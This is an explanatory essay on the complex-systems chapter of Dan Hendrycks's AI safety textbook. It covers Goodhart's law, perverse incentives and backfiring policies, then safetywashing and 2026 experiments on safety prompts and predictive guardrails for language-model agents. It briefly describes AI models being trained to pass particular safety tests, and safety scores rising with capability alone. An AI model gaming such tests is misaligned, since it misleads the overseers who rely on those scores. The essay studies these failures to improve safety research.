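# Checking the second-order effects of AI safety interventions: the complex-systems chapter of Dan Hendrycks's textbook

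## What the chapter says about complex systems and AI

A complex system has many connected parts whose joint behaviour nobody can, in practice, work out by studying the parts separately. Common examples are ant colonies, economies, the weather and the human brain. People who try to change such a system often get results they did not plan, which matters to anyone trying to make artificial intelligence safer. A safety intervention is any step taken to reduce risk from AI, such as a training method, a research programme, a company rule or a law. Its second-order effects are the consequences of how people, organisations or AI systems respond to it. If a law requires companies to test their AI models, the direct effect is that they run the tests, and a second-order effect might be that they start training models to pass those particular tests.

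Chapter 5 of Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers complex systems. Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety and created MMLU, a widely used test of language models. In the essay *Complex systems are hard to control*, the head of the lab where he worked as a doctoral student calls him an early proponent of viewing AI as a complex system.

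The textbook came out in stages, so some references date it 2024 and others 2025. In *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety announced a free online version and an online course. Hendrycks posted the text on the preprint server arXiv on 1 November 2024. CRC Press released the hardback on 31 December 2024, but the copyright page of this first edition is dated 2025. The book has eight chapters in three parts. Chapter 5, on complex systems, runs to about forty pages and closes the part on safety, after chapters on the safety of single AI systems and the methods engineers use to prevent accidents.

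### Bicycles, gases and ant colonies

Hendrycks begins with systems that people can understand part by part. On a bicycle, the pedals pull the chain, which turns the wheel and moves the bicycle. Someone who knows how fast the pedals turn can calculate the bicycle's speed, and can control it by pedaling faster or slower. A gas in a box has too many particles to track this way, on the order of 10²³. But the particles move randomly and independently enough that physicists can use averages to derive how much the pressure will rise for a given rise in temperature.

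Both methods assume that the interactions between parts either follow a fixed sequence that someone can trace or are independent enough to average out. An ant colony meets neither condition. The ants bump into one another at random and exchange chemical signals, so there is no fixed sequence, and each ant's behaviour depends on what other ants are doing, so averaging fails too. These interactions give the colony abilities that no single ant has. Colonies pick the better of two food sources and build bridges out of their members' bodies. Some remember old trails for years, although an individual ant remembers for a few days at most. A hundred army ants placed on the ground will walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands behave like a single organism. Inflation and interest rates similarly arise from many people and firms lending, buying and selling, and even the closest study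 of one isolated firm would not reveal them.

Hendrycks defines complex systems as "systems of many interconnected components that collectively exhibit emergent features". Emergent features belong to the whole system and are absent from every part. In practice, nobody can derive them by analysing the components in isolation.

The words "in practice" matter here. Temperature is also an emergent property, since no single molecule has one, but a gas does not count as complex because physicists worked out, over decades, how its temperature follows from the motion of its molecules. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, also stopped counting as complex once theorists learned to treat pairs of electrons as the basic unit. So complexity is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on what people currently know.

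Hendrycks classes deep learning systems, the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI, as complex. Researchers have found that early layers tend to pick out edges and later ones shapes, but within a layer many units respond to any given feature, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated ones. A network that correctly labels a picture of a cat is therefore unlikely to have one part that detects ears, another for whiskers and another for paws, the way a bicycle has a separate part for each job. When he wrote the chapter, Hendrycks judged that attempts to match tasks to particular components had taken great effort and had few successes. Under the chapter's definition, the classification of deep learning systems as complex could change, as it did for superconductors.

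### Three hallmarks that matter for interventions

No sharp line separates simple systems from complex ones, so Hendrycks lists seven hallmarks of complexity: emergence; feedback and nonlinearity; self-organisation; self-organised criticality, a tendency to stay near tipping points; distributed functionality, where parts share tasks loosely; scalable structure, where properties grow out of proportion to size; and adaptive behaviour. Feedback, self-organisation and adaptation matter most for anyone planning an intervention.

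In a feedback loop, the effects of a change come back to amplify it (positive feedback) or dampen it (negative feedback). Wealth is an example of positive feedback, because richer people have more to invest, earn more, and invest that too. Honeybees collecting water are an example of negative feedback. A bee that finds water dances to send others to it, but first she has to find a bee in the hive to take her load. When too many bees are bringing water, she waits longer and is less likely to dance, so the number of water carriers steadies. Loops like these make a system nonlinear, meaning that you can't reliably predict the size of a result from the size of the change that caused it.

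Hendrycks illustrates the trouble this causes for prediction with the logistic map, a one-line equation for the size of an animal population:

x(n+1) = r · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the largest population the environment could support, and r is the growth rate when nothing limits it. The last factor represents the effect of crowding and hunger. It is close to 1 when x is small, which lets the population grow, and shrinks towards zero as x increases.

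Two populations start almost equal, at 0.400 and 0.401. With r = 3.2, the first becomes 3.2 × 0.400 × 0.600 = 0.7680 after one generation, and the second becomes 3.2 × 0.401 × 0.599 = 0.7686. With r = 3.8, the same step gives 0.9120 and 0.9128. Feeding each answer back into the equation gives the following values, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Generation | r = 3.2, from 0.400 | r = 3.2, from 0.401 | Gap | r = 3.8, from 0.400 | r = 3.8, from 0.401 | Gap |
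|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4010 | 0.0010 | 0.4000 | 0.4010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5702 | 0.5691 | 0.0011 | 0.3050 | 0.3026 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.5415 | 0.5406 | 0.0009 | 0.5954 | 0.6036 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.5225 | 0.5220 | 0.0004 | 0.2943 | 0.3136 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.5151 | 0.5150 | 0.0001 | 0.6322 | 0.5657 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.5134 | 0.5134 | 0.00002 | 0.3908 | 0.2356 | 0.155 |
| 12 | 0.5131 | 0.5131 | 0.000004 | 0.3277 | 0.8209 | 0.493 |

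At r = 3.2, both populations settle into the same cycle, alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. Near that cycle, the gap between them shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size every two generations. At r = 3.8, crowding still pulls a large population down, but growth is so fast that each correction overshoots and small differences grow. By generation 12, the gap is almost 500 times its starting size, and one population is two and a half times the size of the other.

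Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting point chaos. In the logistic map it begins at about r = 3.57, though some higher values still give regular cycles; near r = 3.83, the population repeats the same three sizes. Measuring the starting point more precisely only delays the divergence. Vanderbilt University's *Sensitivity to initial conditions* graphs the same equation at r = 3.99. Paths that start at 0.3 and 0.301 stay close for about ten steps, and moving the second starting point to 0.3000001, ten thousand times closer to the first, keeps them close for longer before they diverge.

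The extra 0.001 can stand for an intervention. At r = 3.2, the system erases it within a dozen generations. At r = 3.8, it changes everything that follows, but nobody could have chosen the direction of the change without knowing the starting population almost perfectly. Neither result is what the person intervening wanted. This carries over to AI only to a limited extent, because the map has a single variable and no interacting parts, so it does not meet the definition of a complex system, and Hendrycks offers no such equation for a laboratory or a parliament. The map does show that someone can know a system's rule exactly and still be unable to forecast where the system will go.

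Self-organisation creates a different difficulty, because the system may have no central control to adjust. No commander tells ants to switch from nest repair to foraging when food turns up, and no one sets the price that buyers and sellers arrive at. Hendrycks argues that neural networks largely organise themselves as well. He grants that training has a top-down element, since an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce its errors, but no engineer decides in advance which part of the network will do what. When someone intervenes in a system like this, its parts adapt to the new conditions in ways that the person did not specify.

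An adaptive system changes what it does when its surroundings change. Honeybees keep their hive between 32 and 36°C; when it gets too hot, they fan their wings at the entrance and send out more bees for water. The brain adapts more flexibly and can handle new problems. Some AI models keep learning from new data after their initial training, and a language model can take up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. A safety intervention changes the surroundings of the system it targets, so an adaptive system will adapt to the intervention too.

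### Systems inside systems

After neural networks, Hendrycks looks for the same hallmarks in the companies and research institutes that build AI, and finds most of them. A company's culture is emergent because it consists of how people deal with one another and isn't a property of any single employee. People choose where to apply, and staff propose many of the projects that managers later pick from. In a research field, a line of work that gets slightly more money early on produces more results and so attracts more money. Laboratories copy one another's successes and adjust to new customers and regulations.

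Politics behaves in a similar way. A campaign for AI safety laws may achieve little for years, then succeed quickly when public support passes a threshold and no other crisis is taking up lawmakers' time. Opponents with little influence cannot keep an issue off the agenda and those with moderate influence may manage to block it, but very powerful opponents may let the debate go ahead because they expect to win. New campaign tactics become less effective as other groups copy them and opponents learn to counter them. All this makes it hard to tell which campaign deserves credit for a law, since an early effort that looked like a failure may have helped it pass. Hendrycks concludes that advocates need a good policy idea, lasting relationships and the patience to keep going until a favourable moment.

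The hallmarks of complex systems fit some of Hendrycks's examples better than others. He defines scalable structure by how properties grow with size. Among cities in one country, for instance, the length of roads and pipes grows more slowly than population, while crime grows faster. But his only evidence of scalable structure in political systems is that they have local and national levels, which doesn't show how their properties grow with size. The section on companies and institutes leaves this hallmark out. The case for feedback, self-organisation and adaptation is stronger, because Hendrycks can point to people who respond to one another and to changes in the rules.

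Hendrycks uses the term nested complexity for complex systems that sit inside one another, as AI systems sit inside companies and companies inside societies. Suppose a government forbids the release of any AI model that fails a certain safety test. Engineers retrain a model until it passes, which may alter behaviour the test does not cover. Managers move staff onto the test from other safety work. Academics notice where the jobs and grants are and change their research topics. Companies that dislike the rule start lobbying, and the campaigners who won it turn to their next demand. A rule meant to change the model has also affected the laboratory, the research field and the politics, and changes at each level affect the others.

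### Puzzles, problems and wicked problems

Hendrycks also sorts challenges by the kind of system they come from. A sudoku is a puzzle because it has one correct answer and the solver starts with all the necessary information. A car that will not start is a problem. The mechanic has to investigate, and more than one repair might work, but everyone can tell when the car runs again. Both puzzles and problems can be solved by analyzing them part by part.

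Hendrycks calls inequality, misinformation and climate change wicked problems. A wicked problem has no single explanation. People can reasonably trace it to different causes, each of which points to a different remedy. Some remedies are better than others, but none is fully right, and there is no clear point at which the problem is solved. Because the parts of the system depend on one another, a remedy that eases the original problem may create a new one. Each case is also unique. Introducing predators to control pests has worked in some ecosystems and gone badly in others, so success in one is weak evidence about the next.

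Hendrycks classes AI safety as a wicked problem. AI systems and the societies that use them are both complex, so the difficulties that arise between them are likely to be wicked. He expects no single correct approach and no point at which AI safety is solved, only continuing work that makes matters better or worse. The larger task can still include puzzles and problems that are not wicked. For example, a fault in the software that monitors a model may have a definite cause and a repair that clearly works.

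Classifying a problem as wicked changes which plans are sensible. Hendrycks warns that trying a solution to a wicked problem is often the only way to find out how good it is, and that the attempt may do unforeseen damage. A mechanic, by contrast, can usually undo a repair that fails.

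## How interventions fail or backfire

Hendrycks describes three main ways for an intervention in a complex system to fail or make matters worse. People may raise a score without improving what it stands for, a reward may make waste or harm profitable, or people may adapt to a new rule until things are back where they started. He calls the first problem Goodhart's law and discusses it in Chapter 3, on the safety of single AI systems. He discusses the other two in section 5.3.3, in the chapter on complex systems, where he does not use the term "Goodhart's law".

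### Goodhart's law and the rats of Hanoi

Many goals are hard to measure, so people rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A city that wants fewer rats might count dead ones. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal when people or machines are under pressure to improve the proxy. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

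Hendrycks calls the total effort that goes into raising the score on a proxy "optimization pressure". It depends on the size of the reward, the ability of whoever is pursuing it and the time they have had. When the pressure is low, a rough proxy may work well, because the obvious way to raise the score is to do what the proxy's designer wanted. As the pressure increases, people find other ways to raise the score, and some of those fail to advance the designer's goal or even harm it.

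His main example from outside AI is Hanoi in 1902. Rats were breeding in the city's new sewers, and officials feared an outbreak of plague. The French colonial administration offered a bounty for every rat killed and, to make collection easier, asked only for the tail. Some people bred rats themselves. Others cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails.

If the administration had asked for whole carcasses, it would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, but not from breeding rats, which is profitable whenever the bounty is higher than the cost of raising one. Once people were breeding rats as well as hunting them, more tails no longer reliably meant fewer live rats and could mean more.

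Hendrycks writes that this reversal happened, but he gives no figures for the tails or the rats. He takes the story from a 2023 article by Yohan John and colleagues about why proxies fail in general. The story explains the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how much harm the bounty did.

Choosing a better proxy is hard. A company that wants lasting profits may set its sales department a quarterly sales target, and the department may then judge its staff by how many calls they make. Each step seems reasonable, but staff can meet their target with short, useless calls that lower sales. When people learn to game a target, managers can raise or change it, but people then learn to game the new one. Hendrycks thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes too far, because some proxies withstand much more pressure than others.

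### The cobra effect

In Hanoi, people gamed the proxy on purpose, but a proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four types of failure. The simplest, which they call regressional, comes from random error:

M = G + random error

Here G is the goal and M is the measure. Suppose a city ranks its rat catchers by how many rats they catch in one month, and that skill and luck each follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the differences between catchers. If a catcher brings in 20 more rats than average, then on average 10 of those extra rats are due to skill and 10 to luck. So if the city picks the top scorers, it is partly picking the lucky ones.

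In the extremal type, the relationship between a measure and a goal holds in ordinary conditions but breaks down in unusual ones. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. In the causal type, the intervention changes the relationship. A developer who fills a windy area with windmills may alter the wind enough to make the original measurements useless. In the adversarial type, someone else with different aims acts in a way that breaks the relationship.

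Manheim and Garrabrant treat the cobra effect as a form of the adversarial type. What sets it apart is that the regulator gives people the motive, usually by paying them:

new goal = old goal + regulator's measure

When a reward makes people care about a measure, they look for ways to raise it that the regulator didn't consider. In Hanoi, people bred rats to collect the bounty. In other adversarial cases, the regulator offers no reward, but people exploit the choice of measure for their own aims. The remedy also depends on the cause. If luck is distorting the scores, no rat catcher has done anything wrong, and the city can discount the highest scores. But the city has to change the bounty if people are breeding rats to collect it.

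The name comes from a story, often set in Delhi, about British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes. The story may not be true. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "supposed" situation, place it only in "colonial India" and give no date. It illustrates how a bounty could backfire, but it isn't evidence that bounties do.

### A subsidy worth more than the fuel

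A perverse incentive rewards people for doing something its designers did not want. Hendrycks's clearest example is the Renewable Heat Incentive. In 2012 a government department in Northern Ireland began to subsidise businesses that heated with renewable fuels such as wood pellets. It set the subsidy slightly higher than the cost of the pellets, so businesses could make money by burning more than they needed. People reportedly heated empty buildings, and the affair became known as the "Cash for Ash" scandal.

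Hendrycks gives neither the rate of the subsidy nor the price of the fuel, but the logic does not depend on the exact figures. Let s be the subsidy for each kilowatt-hour of heat, f the cost of the fuel needed to produce it, and Q the number of kilowatt-hours. A business that heats an empty building earns

profit = Q × (s − f)

If s is even slightly below f, heating an empty building loses money, but the business still gets cheap heat for the rooms it uses, as the department wanted. If s is slightly above f, every extra hour of burning adds to the profit. At an illustrative margin of one penny per kilowatt-hour, a 100-kilowatt boiler that runs all year would produce 876,000 kilowatt-hours and make a profit of £8,760, even if the building were empty.

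The owner also has to pay for the boiler, which is a reason to offer generous support, but a one-off grant could cover that cost without rewarding anyone for burning more fuel. A limit on subsidised heat would at least have capped the waste.

The Northern Ireland case overlaps somewhat with Goodhart's law, because the department had a target for the share of energy that came from renewable sources, and pellets burned in an empty building counted towards it. However, the Hanoi scheme failed because tails stopped being a sign of fewer rats, while officials in Northern Ireland could have measured every unit of heat correctly and still have paid people to waste it.

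### Road signs that distract drivers

An intervention can also backfire when nobody stands to gain from it. Hendrycks cites a study which found that road signs showing the number of recent deaths led to more accidents. The signs were in Texas and showed the statewide count. *Can Behavioral Interventions Be Too Salient?*, a Cato Institute summary by Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen of their own research, gives the example "1,669 deaths this year on Texas roads".

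Texas displayed the count for only one week in each month, so Hall and Madsen could compare crashes on the same stretches of road in that week and in the rest of the month. This makes it unlikely that they were comparing dangerous roads with safe ones. They used 880 signs and every recorded crash in the state from 2010 to 2017. They also ran placebo tests, checking for the same pattern where the messages could not have caused it.

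*Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020), an early version of the study, put the increase in crashes at between 4.5% and 8.0%. The version that *Science* published in 2022 reported the lowest figure in that range. Crashes rose by 4.5% over the ten kilometres of road after a sign, according to U of T News' *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* (2022). The abstract, which the news site Medical Brief reprinted, also gives smaller estimates of 1.52% and 1.35% for campaign weeks. All of these estimates indicate that the messages made driving more dangerous.

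Hendrycks writes that the signs increased both accidents and deaths, but the evidence for deaths is weaker. Hall and Madsen's estimate of 16 extra deaths and 2,600 extra crashes a year in Texas is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Hendrycks is suitably cautious about the cause, saying only that the signs may distract drivers. Hall and Madsen propose the same explanation, and Madsen told Medical Brief that the messages seemed to take up less of drivers' attention on simpler stretches of road.

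### Stable states and Mexico City's driving ban

A stable state is a condition to which a system tends to return after a disturbance. Hendrycks compares it to a ball in a valley. If someone kicks the ball up a slope, gravity brings it back. He calls whatever returns a complex system to its stable state a restoring force. A simple example is the negative feedback that steadies the number of honeybees collecting water. Restoring forces help preserve a state people like, but they also make it harder to change one they don't.

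He applies the idea to Mexico City, which introduced Hoy No Circula ("today it does not circulate") in 1989 to reduce traffic and air pollution. The programme bans most cars from the roads on one weekday a week, set by the last digit of the licence plate. In Hendrycks's account, emissions fell at first and then rose above their old level, because people bought extra cars to drive on the forbidden day. These tended to be cheap, old and polluting. The stable state is the amount of driving that people want or need to do, and their efforts to get around the rule are the restoring force.

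Suppose the ban covers every car and the last digits of licence plates are spread evenly over the five weekdays, so that it takes 20% of cars off the road each weekday. If people respond by buying 25% more cars, the number allowed on the road each weekday returns to its original level (1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00). At weekends, when the original ban did not apply, 25% more cars are available than before. If the added cars pollute more than the existing ones, pollution can return to its former level well before the number of cars has grown by 25%.

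The main study's conclusions are more cautious than the book's. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used frequent readings from the city's air monitoring stations and found no evidence, across several pollutants and statistical models, that the ban improved air quality. He also found signs that the ban had put more vehicles into circulation and shifted the mix towards dirtier ones.

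Davis supports the claims that the policy failed and that people bought more cars. He does not support an initial fall in emissions, and his finding of no improvement does not show that the air got worse. His result fits the picture of the valley better than Hendrycks's own account does, since a restoring force should bring the ball back to the bottom, not leave it higher up the opposite slope.

Mexico City extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008. Officials expected this to cut pollution by about 15%, according to Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air*. In a later study, Davis found little evidence that the extension had improved the air either.

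### Sparrows and the Great Famine

The deadliest case in the chapter is China's Four Pests campaign. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government told people to exterminate rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were on the list because they eat grain, but they also eat insects that damage crops. Hendrycks writes that locusts multiplied once the sparrows were gone and destroyed more grain than the sparrows had. He adds that many people consider this one cause of the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which tens of millions starved.

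When Hendrycks wrote the book, the link between the sparrows and the famine rested mostly on historians' accounts. Frank, Wang and colleagues have since tried to measure it in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so they used climate, soil and modern bird sightings to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They took harvest figures from local histories, which county committees compiled decades later and had little reason to falsify. The sample covers 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965.

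They then compared how counties changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If the campaign did the damage, places that suited sparrows should have fared worse than other places after 1958, but not before. From 1954 to 1957, the half of counties that suited sparrows best had about 0.5 more deaths a year per 1,000 people than the other half. From 1958 to 1961, the difference was 3.2. After weighting counties by population and allowing for lasting differences between them, Frank and colleagues estimated 5.1 additional deaths per 1,000 people a year.

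Harvests followed the same pattern. For each standard deviation increase in a county's suitability for sparrows, rice output fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat output by an extra 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the counties that suited sparrows. Bad weather or a labour shortage would probably have hurt all three crops, so this supports blaming insects. The evidence is not conclusive, because the government began to let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves in 1960, and hungry farmers had good reason to do so.

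Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of nationwide crop losses during the famine and about 1.95 million deaths (roughly 6.5% of the famine's total) to the killing of sparrows. These estimates rely on stronger assumptions than the comparison between counties, including that the damage grew in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows.

The lost grain explains only some of these deaths. The state took a quota of each county's harvest and raised the quotas in the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because officials expected harvests there to grow, the same mistaken belief that had led to the killing of the sparrows. Frank and colleagues doubt that losing the sparrows would have killed so many people without this policy.

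The study suggests two changes to the chapter. Hendrycks lists poor weather among the causes of the famine, but Frank and colleagues cite later research that found no abnormal weather in those years. Hendrycks also presents the rise in locusts as a fact. Many reports describe insect outbreaks, but the county histories did not record them systematically, so Frank and colleagues could only infer them from what happened to the crops. The usual figure of two billion sparrows killed is also uncertain. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), based on an interview with one of the team, notes that researchers are sceptical of it because local officials had political reasons to exaggerate.

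A restoring force explains only part of this. Hendrycks suggests that farming has a stable state in which wildlife takes some of the crop, so when one species disappears, another eats its share. That would explain why killing sparrows saved no grain, but not why harvests fell so far. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) uses the killing of crop-eating birds as an example of the causal type of Goodhart's law, which fits better. The planners knew that sparrows ate grain and treated dead sparrows as a proxy for grain saved. But killing the sparrows also removed a check on insects, so the proxy failed without anyone gaming it.

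The biologist Zhu Xi foresaw the problem and warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import replacements. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1960, after further protests from scientists, he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. By then sparrows had almost disappeared from China, which reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

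Hendrycks's remaining cases are the cane toads that Australia imported to eat beetles, a football rule that gave Barbados a reason to score an own goal, the spread of antibiotic resistance, and the successes against smallpox, ozone depletion and smoking.

### Moving the valley

Hendrycks suggests changing the conditions that make an unwanted state stable, like reshaping the ground so that a ball settles where people want it rather than repeatedly kicking it uphill. He warns that his accounts of stable states and restoring forces are "largely speculative", and that caveat also applies to this remedy.

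His example is cycling in the Netherlands. As cars became cheaper in the twentieth century, more Dutch people bought them, and accidents increased. In the 1970s, protesters angry about the number of children killed by cars persuaded politicians to build an extensive network of cycle routes. The routes made cycling safer and easier, and some journeys became quicker by bike than by car. Good cycle routes weaken people's reasons to drive, whereas a driving ban leaves those reasons in place and encourages people to look for loopholes.

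According to a 2018 report that Hendrycks cites, people in the Netherlands make about 27% of their trips by bike, the highest share of any country in the report. He does not give the share before the country began building cycle routes, so the figure doesn't show how much difference the routes made. He also points out that the country is fairly flat, which makes cycling easier. He thinks cycle routes probably worked better than driving restrictions would have, which is plausible, but he does not compare the Netherlands with a similar country that chose restrictions.

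## How to check an AI safety intervention before acting

Officials in Northern Ireland could have found the flaw in their heating subsidy by comparing it with the price of wood pellets. The harm from the Texas road signs was much harder to foresee. Hendrycks's advice covers both situations. He recommends thinking through the indirect consequences of a safety intervention before acting, and expecting to miss some of them (section 3.6, on safety and general capabilities, and sections 5.3.1 and 5.3.4 of the complex-systems chapter).

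Much of this advice goes back to *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of online posts by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside. They urged researchers to treat AI safety as a complex-systems problem and to avoid improving AI's general capabilities as a side effect of their work.

### Counting more than one risk

In section 3.6, Hendrycks warns that safety research can paradoxically reduce safety. A project that lowers one risk may raise another, so he asks researchers to measure its effects on several sources of risk, including those they were not trying to reduce. An equation from his chapter on safety engineering helps to explain why:

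total risk = sum over all hazards of (probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability)

His example is a slippery floor. Probability is the chance that someone crossing it falls, severity depends on how hard the floor is, exposure on how many people cross it, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break. He offers the equation as an aid to thinking, not as rigorous mathematics.

Suppose a new training method halves the chance that a conversation with a chatbot does harm. If the better chatbot attracts three times as many conversations, the total expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). A researcher who measured only the harm per conversation would see an improvement and miss the increase in total harm.

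Safety research has a capabilities externality when it makes AI systems more capable in general as a side effect. The book's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers from a language model and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Safety researchers helped develop the method because it can teach a system a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

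It also made language models much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. Later that year OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition between AI companies.

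How much safety research is to blame for that competition depends on what would have happened without the research. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, and might soon have found a similar method. Extra capability can also reduce some risks, since a model that understands a request better makes fewer mistakes. But such a model also gives more help to people with harmful aims, so Hendrycks wants researchers to look at several risks at once.

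### Testing whether a safety score measures safety

Capabilities externalities are easy to overlook when a general improvement in AI also raises scores on safety tests. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, proposed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ran dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each safety test correlated with their capability scores.

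If the correlation is close to 1, a company can expect its safety score to rise whenever it builds a stronger model, even if it does no safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting that rise as progress on safety. They found a high correlation for many popular tests, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Other tests had a weak or negative correlation. For instance, more capable models did worse on a test that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a hazard.

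A high correlation suggests that ordinary progress in AI is already improving whatever the test measures, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even though truthfulness is still important. Researchers can check a training method the same way by scoring a model on safety and capability before and after using it, then asking whether safety improved more than the gain in capability would predict.

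### Trials and cautious scaling

In section 5.3.1, Hendrycks argues that theory alone will miss some hazards, so making AI safe will take some trial and error. He also doubts that anyone can design a large, flawless system from scratch, so he recommends starting with small, safe systems and scaling them up cautiously. A system that is safe when small may not stay safe as it grows, so one early trial is not enough.

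Two of his lessons concern safeguards people might otherwise trust. A subgoal can displace the goal it was supposed to serve, as in the sales calls example. Keeping humans in the loop to supervise or approve an AI system's actions does not guarantee safety either.

This advice is in tension with his warning that trying a solution to a wicked problem may do lasting damage. Simulations avoid part of this difficulty, because a safety measure can fail in one without hurting anybody. Two experiments from 2026 show what researchers can learn from such trials.

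*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tests whether telling AI agents to behave safely improves how they behave as a group. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist who has treated sexual offenders for more than twenty years, had often seen them learn to express remorse without changing what they did. He registered his plans in advance and ran four studies, with a total of 1,584 simulations of interacting language-model agents.

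In the first study, of 150 simulations, he put agents in groups of ten and varied how many received safety instructions. He scored each group on an index of collective pathology, which covers behaviour such as suppressing dissent and violating boundaries. Instructing more agents lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 standard deviations in Japanese. In a second study, of 16 languages, the instructions had the intended effect in eight and made no difference or made matters worse in the other eight.

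Fukui then told some agents to think as individuals, hoping to counteract the pressure to conform. Those agents became the main source of the pathology, and conformity in their groups stayed above 84%.

The evidence for harm in Japanese is weaker than the evidence for a benefit in English. The first Japanese result had a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 26. When Fukui repeated the test on three families of models, the benefit in English appeared in all of them, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. He also gave the instructions in prompts rather than retraining the models, so his results may not carry over to safety training. They do show why a trial should cover the conditions in which people will use a system, since a developer who tested these instructions only in English would have seen nothing wrong.

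The other experiment tested a safeguard in which a second model predicts the consequences of an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could consult them as advice, and agents that had to pass a gate, which sent an action back for revision if the prediction looked risky. The experiment used four language models on digital office-style workflows and simulated household chores. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the gate.

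| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks confirmed as done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer on digital tasks. On household tasks, the share confirmed as done safely rose for one model and fell for the other three, although two of those falls were small. With the gate, agents also processed about 6.3 times as much text per digital task and 3.2 times as much per household task. Offering predictions as advice required less processing but helped less, and it lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM on digital tasks.

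Zhao and colleagues also studied why the gate sometimes helped. They found that predictions became less reliable further into the future. Because most actions are harmless, a predictor could also be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones. When they deliberately corrupted the predictions, the gate sometimes still improved safety. It may therefore work partly by making an agent stop and reconsider, which a simpler safeguard might also do.

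The scores without the gate are also relevant to the safetywashing test, because the safety score did not simply rise with the number of digital tasks completed. Qwen completed the fewest tasks but had the best safety score, while GPT-5.6-Terra completed the most and came second on safety. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, though, and completing tasks is only one kind of capability.

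### Looking for the conditions behind a problem

Trials can show what an intervention does without showing whether it addresses the right problem. In section 5.3.4, Hendrycks compares some interventions to a sticking plaster over a deeper fault. He advises asking whether another problem would soon arise if the immediate one were solved. If so, he recommends looking for systemic factors, the background conditions that make many different failures more likely.

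He illustrates this with the leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. One explanation is that workers let water into pipes, where it reacted with other chemicals. Another is that managers had neglected the safety systems and staff training. Hendrycks prefers the second because, with standards that low, some other mistake would probably have caused a disaster. Punishing the workers would have left the plant just as dangerous.

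Hendrycks stresses competition most among the systemic factors in AI. Companies racing to release products have a reason to skip safety measures, and fixing a fault in one product does not remove that reason. He also lists regulation, public concern, the cost of safety and safety culture.

Hendrycks does not turn his advice into a checklist. The following questions are a synthesis of his advice and the lessons of the two experiments:

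- What is the intervention supposed to achieve, and could someone improve the measure of success without achieving it?
- Which other risks might it increase, including by making AI more capable or more widely used?
- How will the companies, people and AI systems it affects respond?
- If it works, what problem is likely to come next?
- Does it change the systemic factors behind the problem?
- Can people try it on a small scale, in varied conditions, and undo it if it fails?

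### Applying the questions to a limit on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a safety intervention for the AI industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

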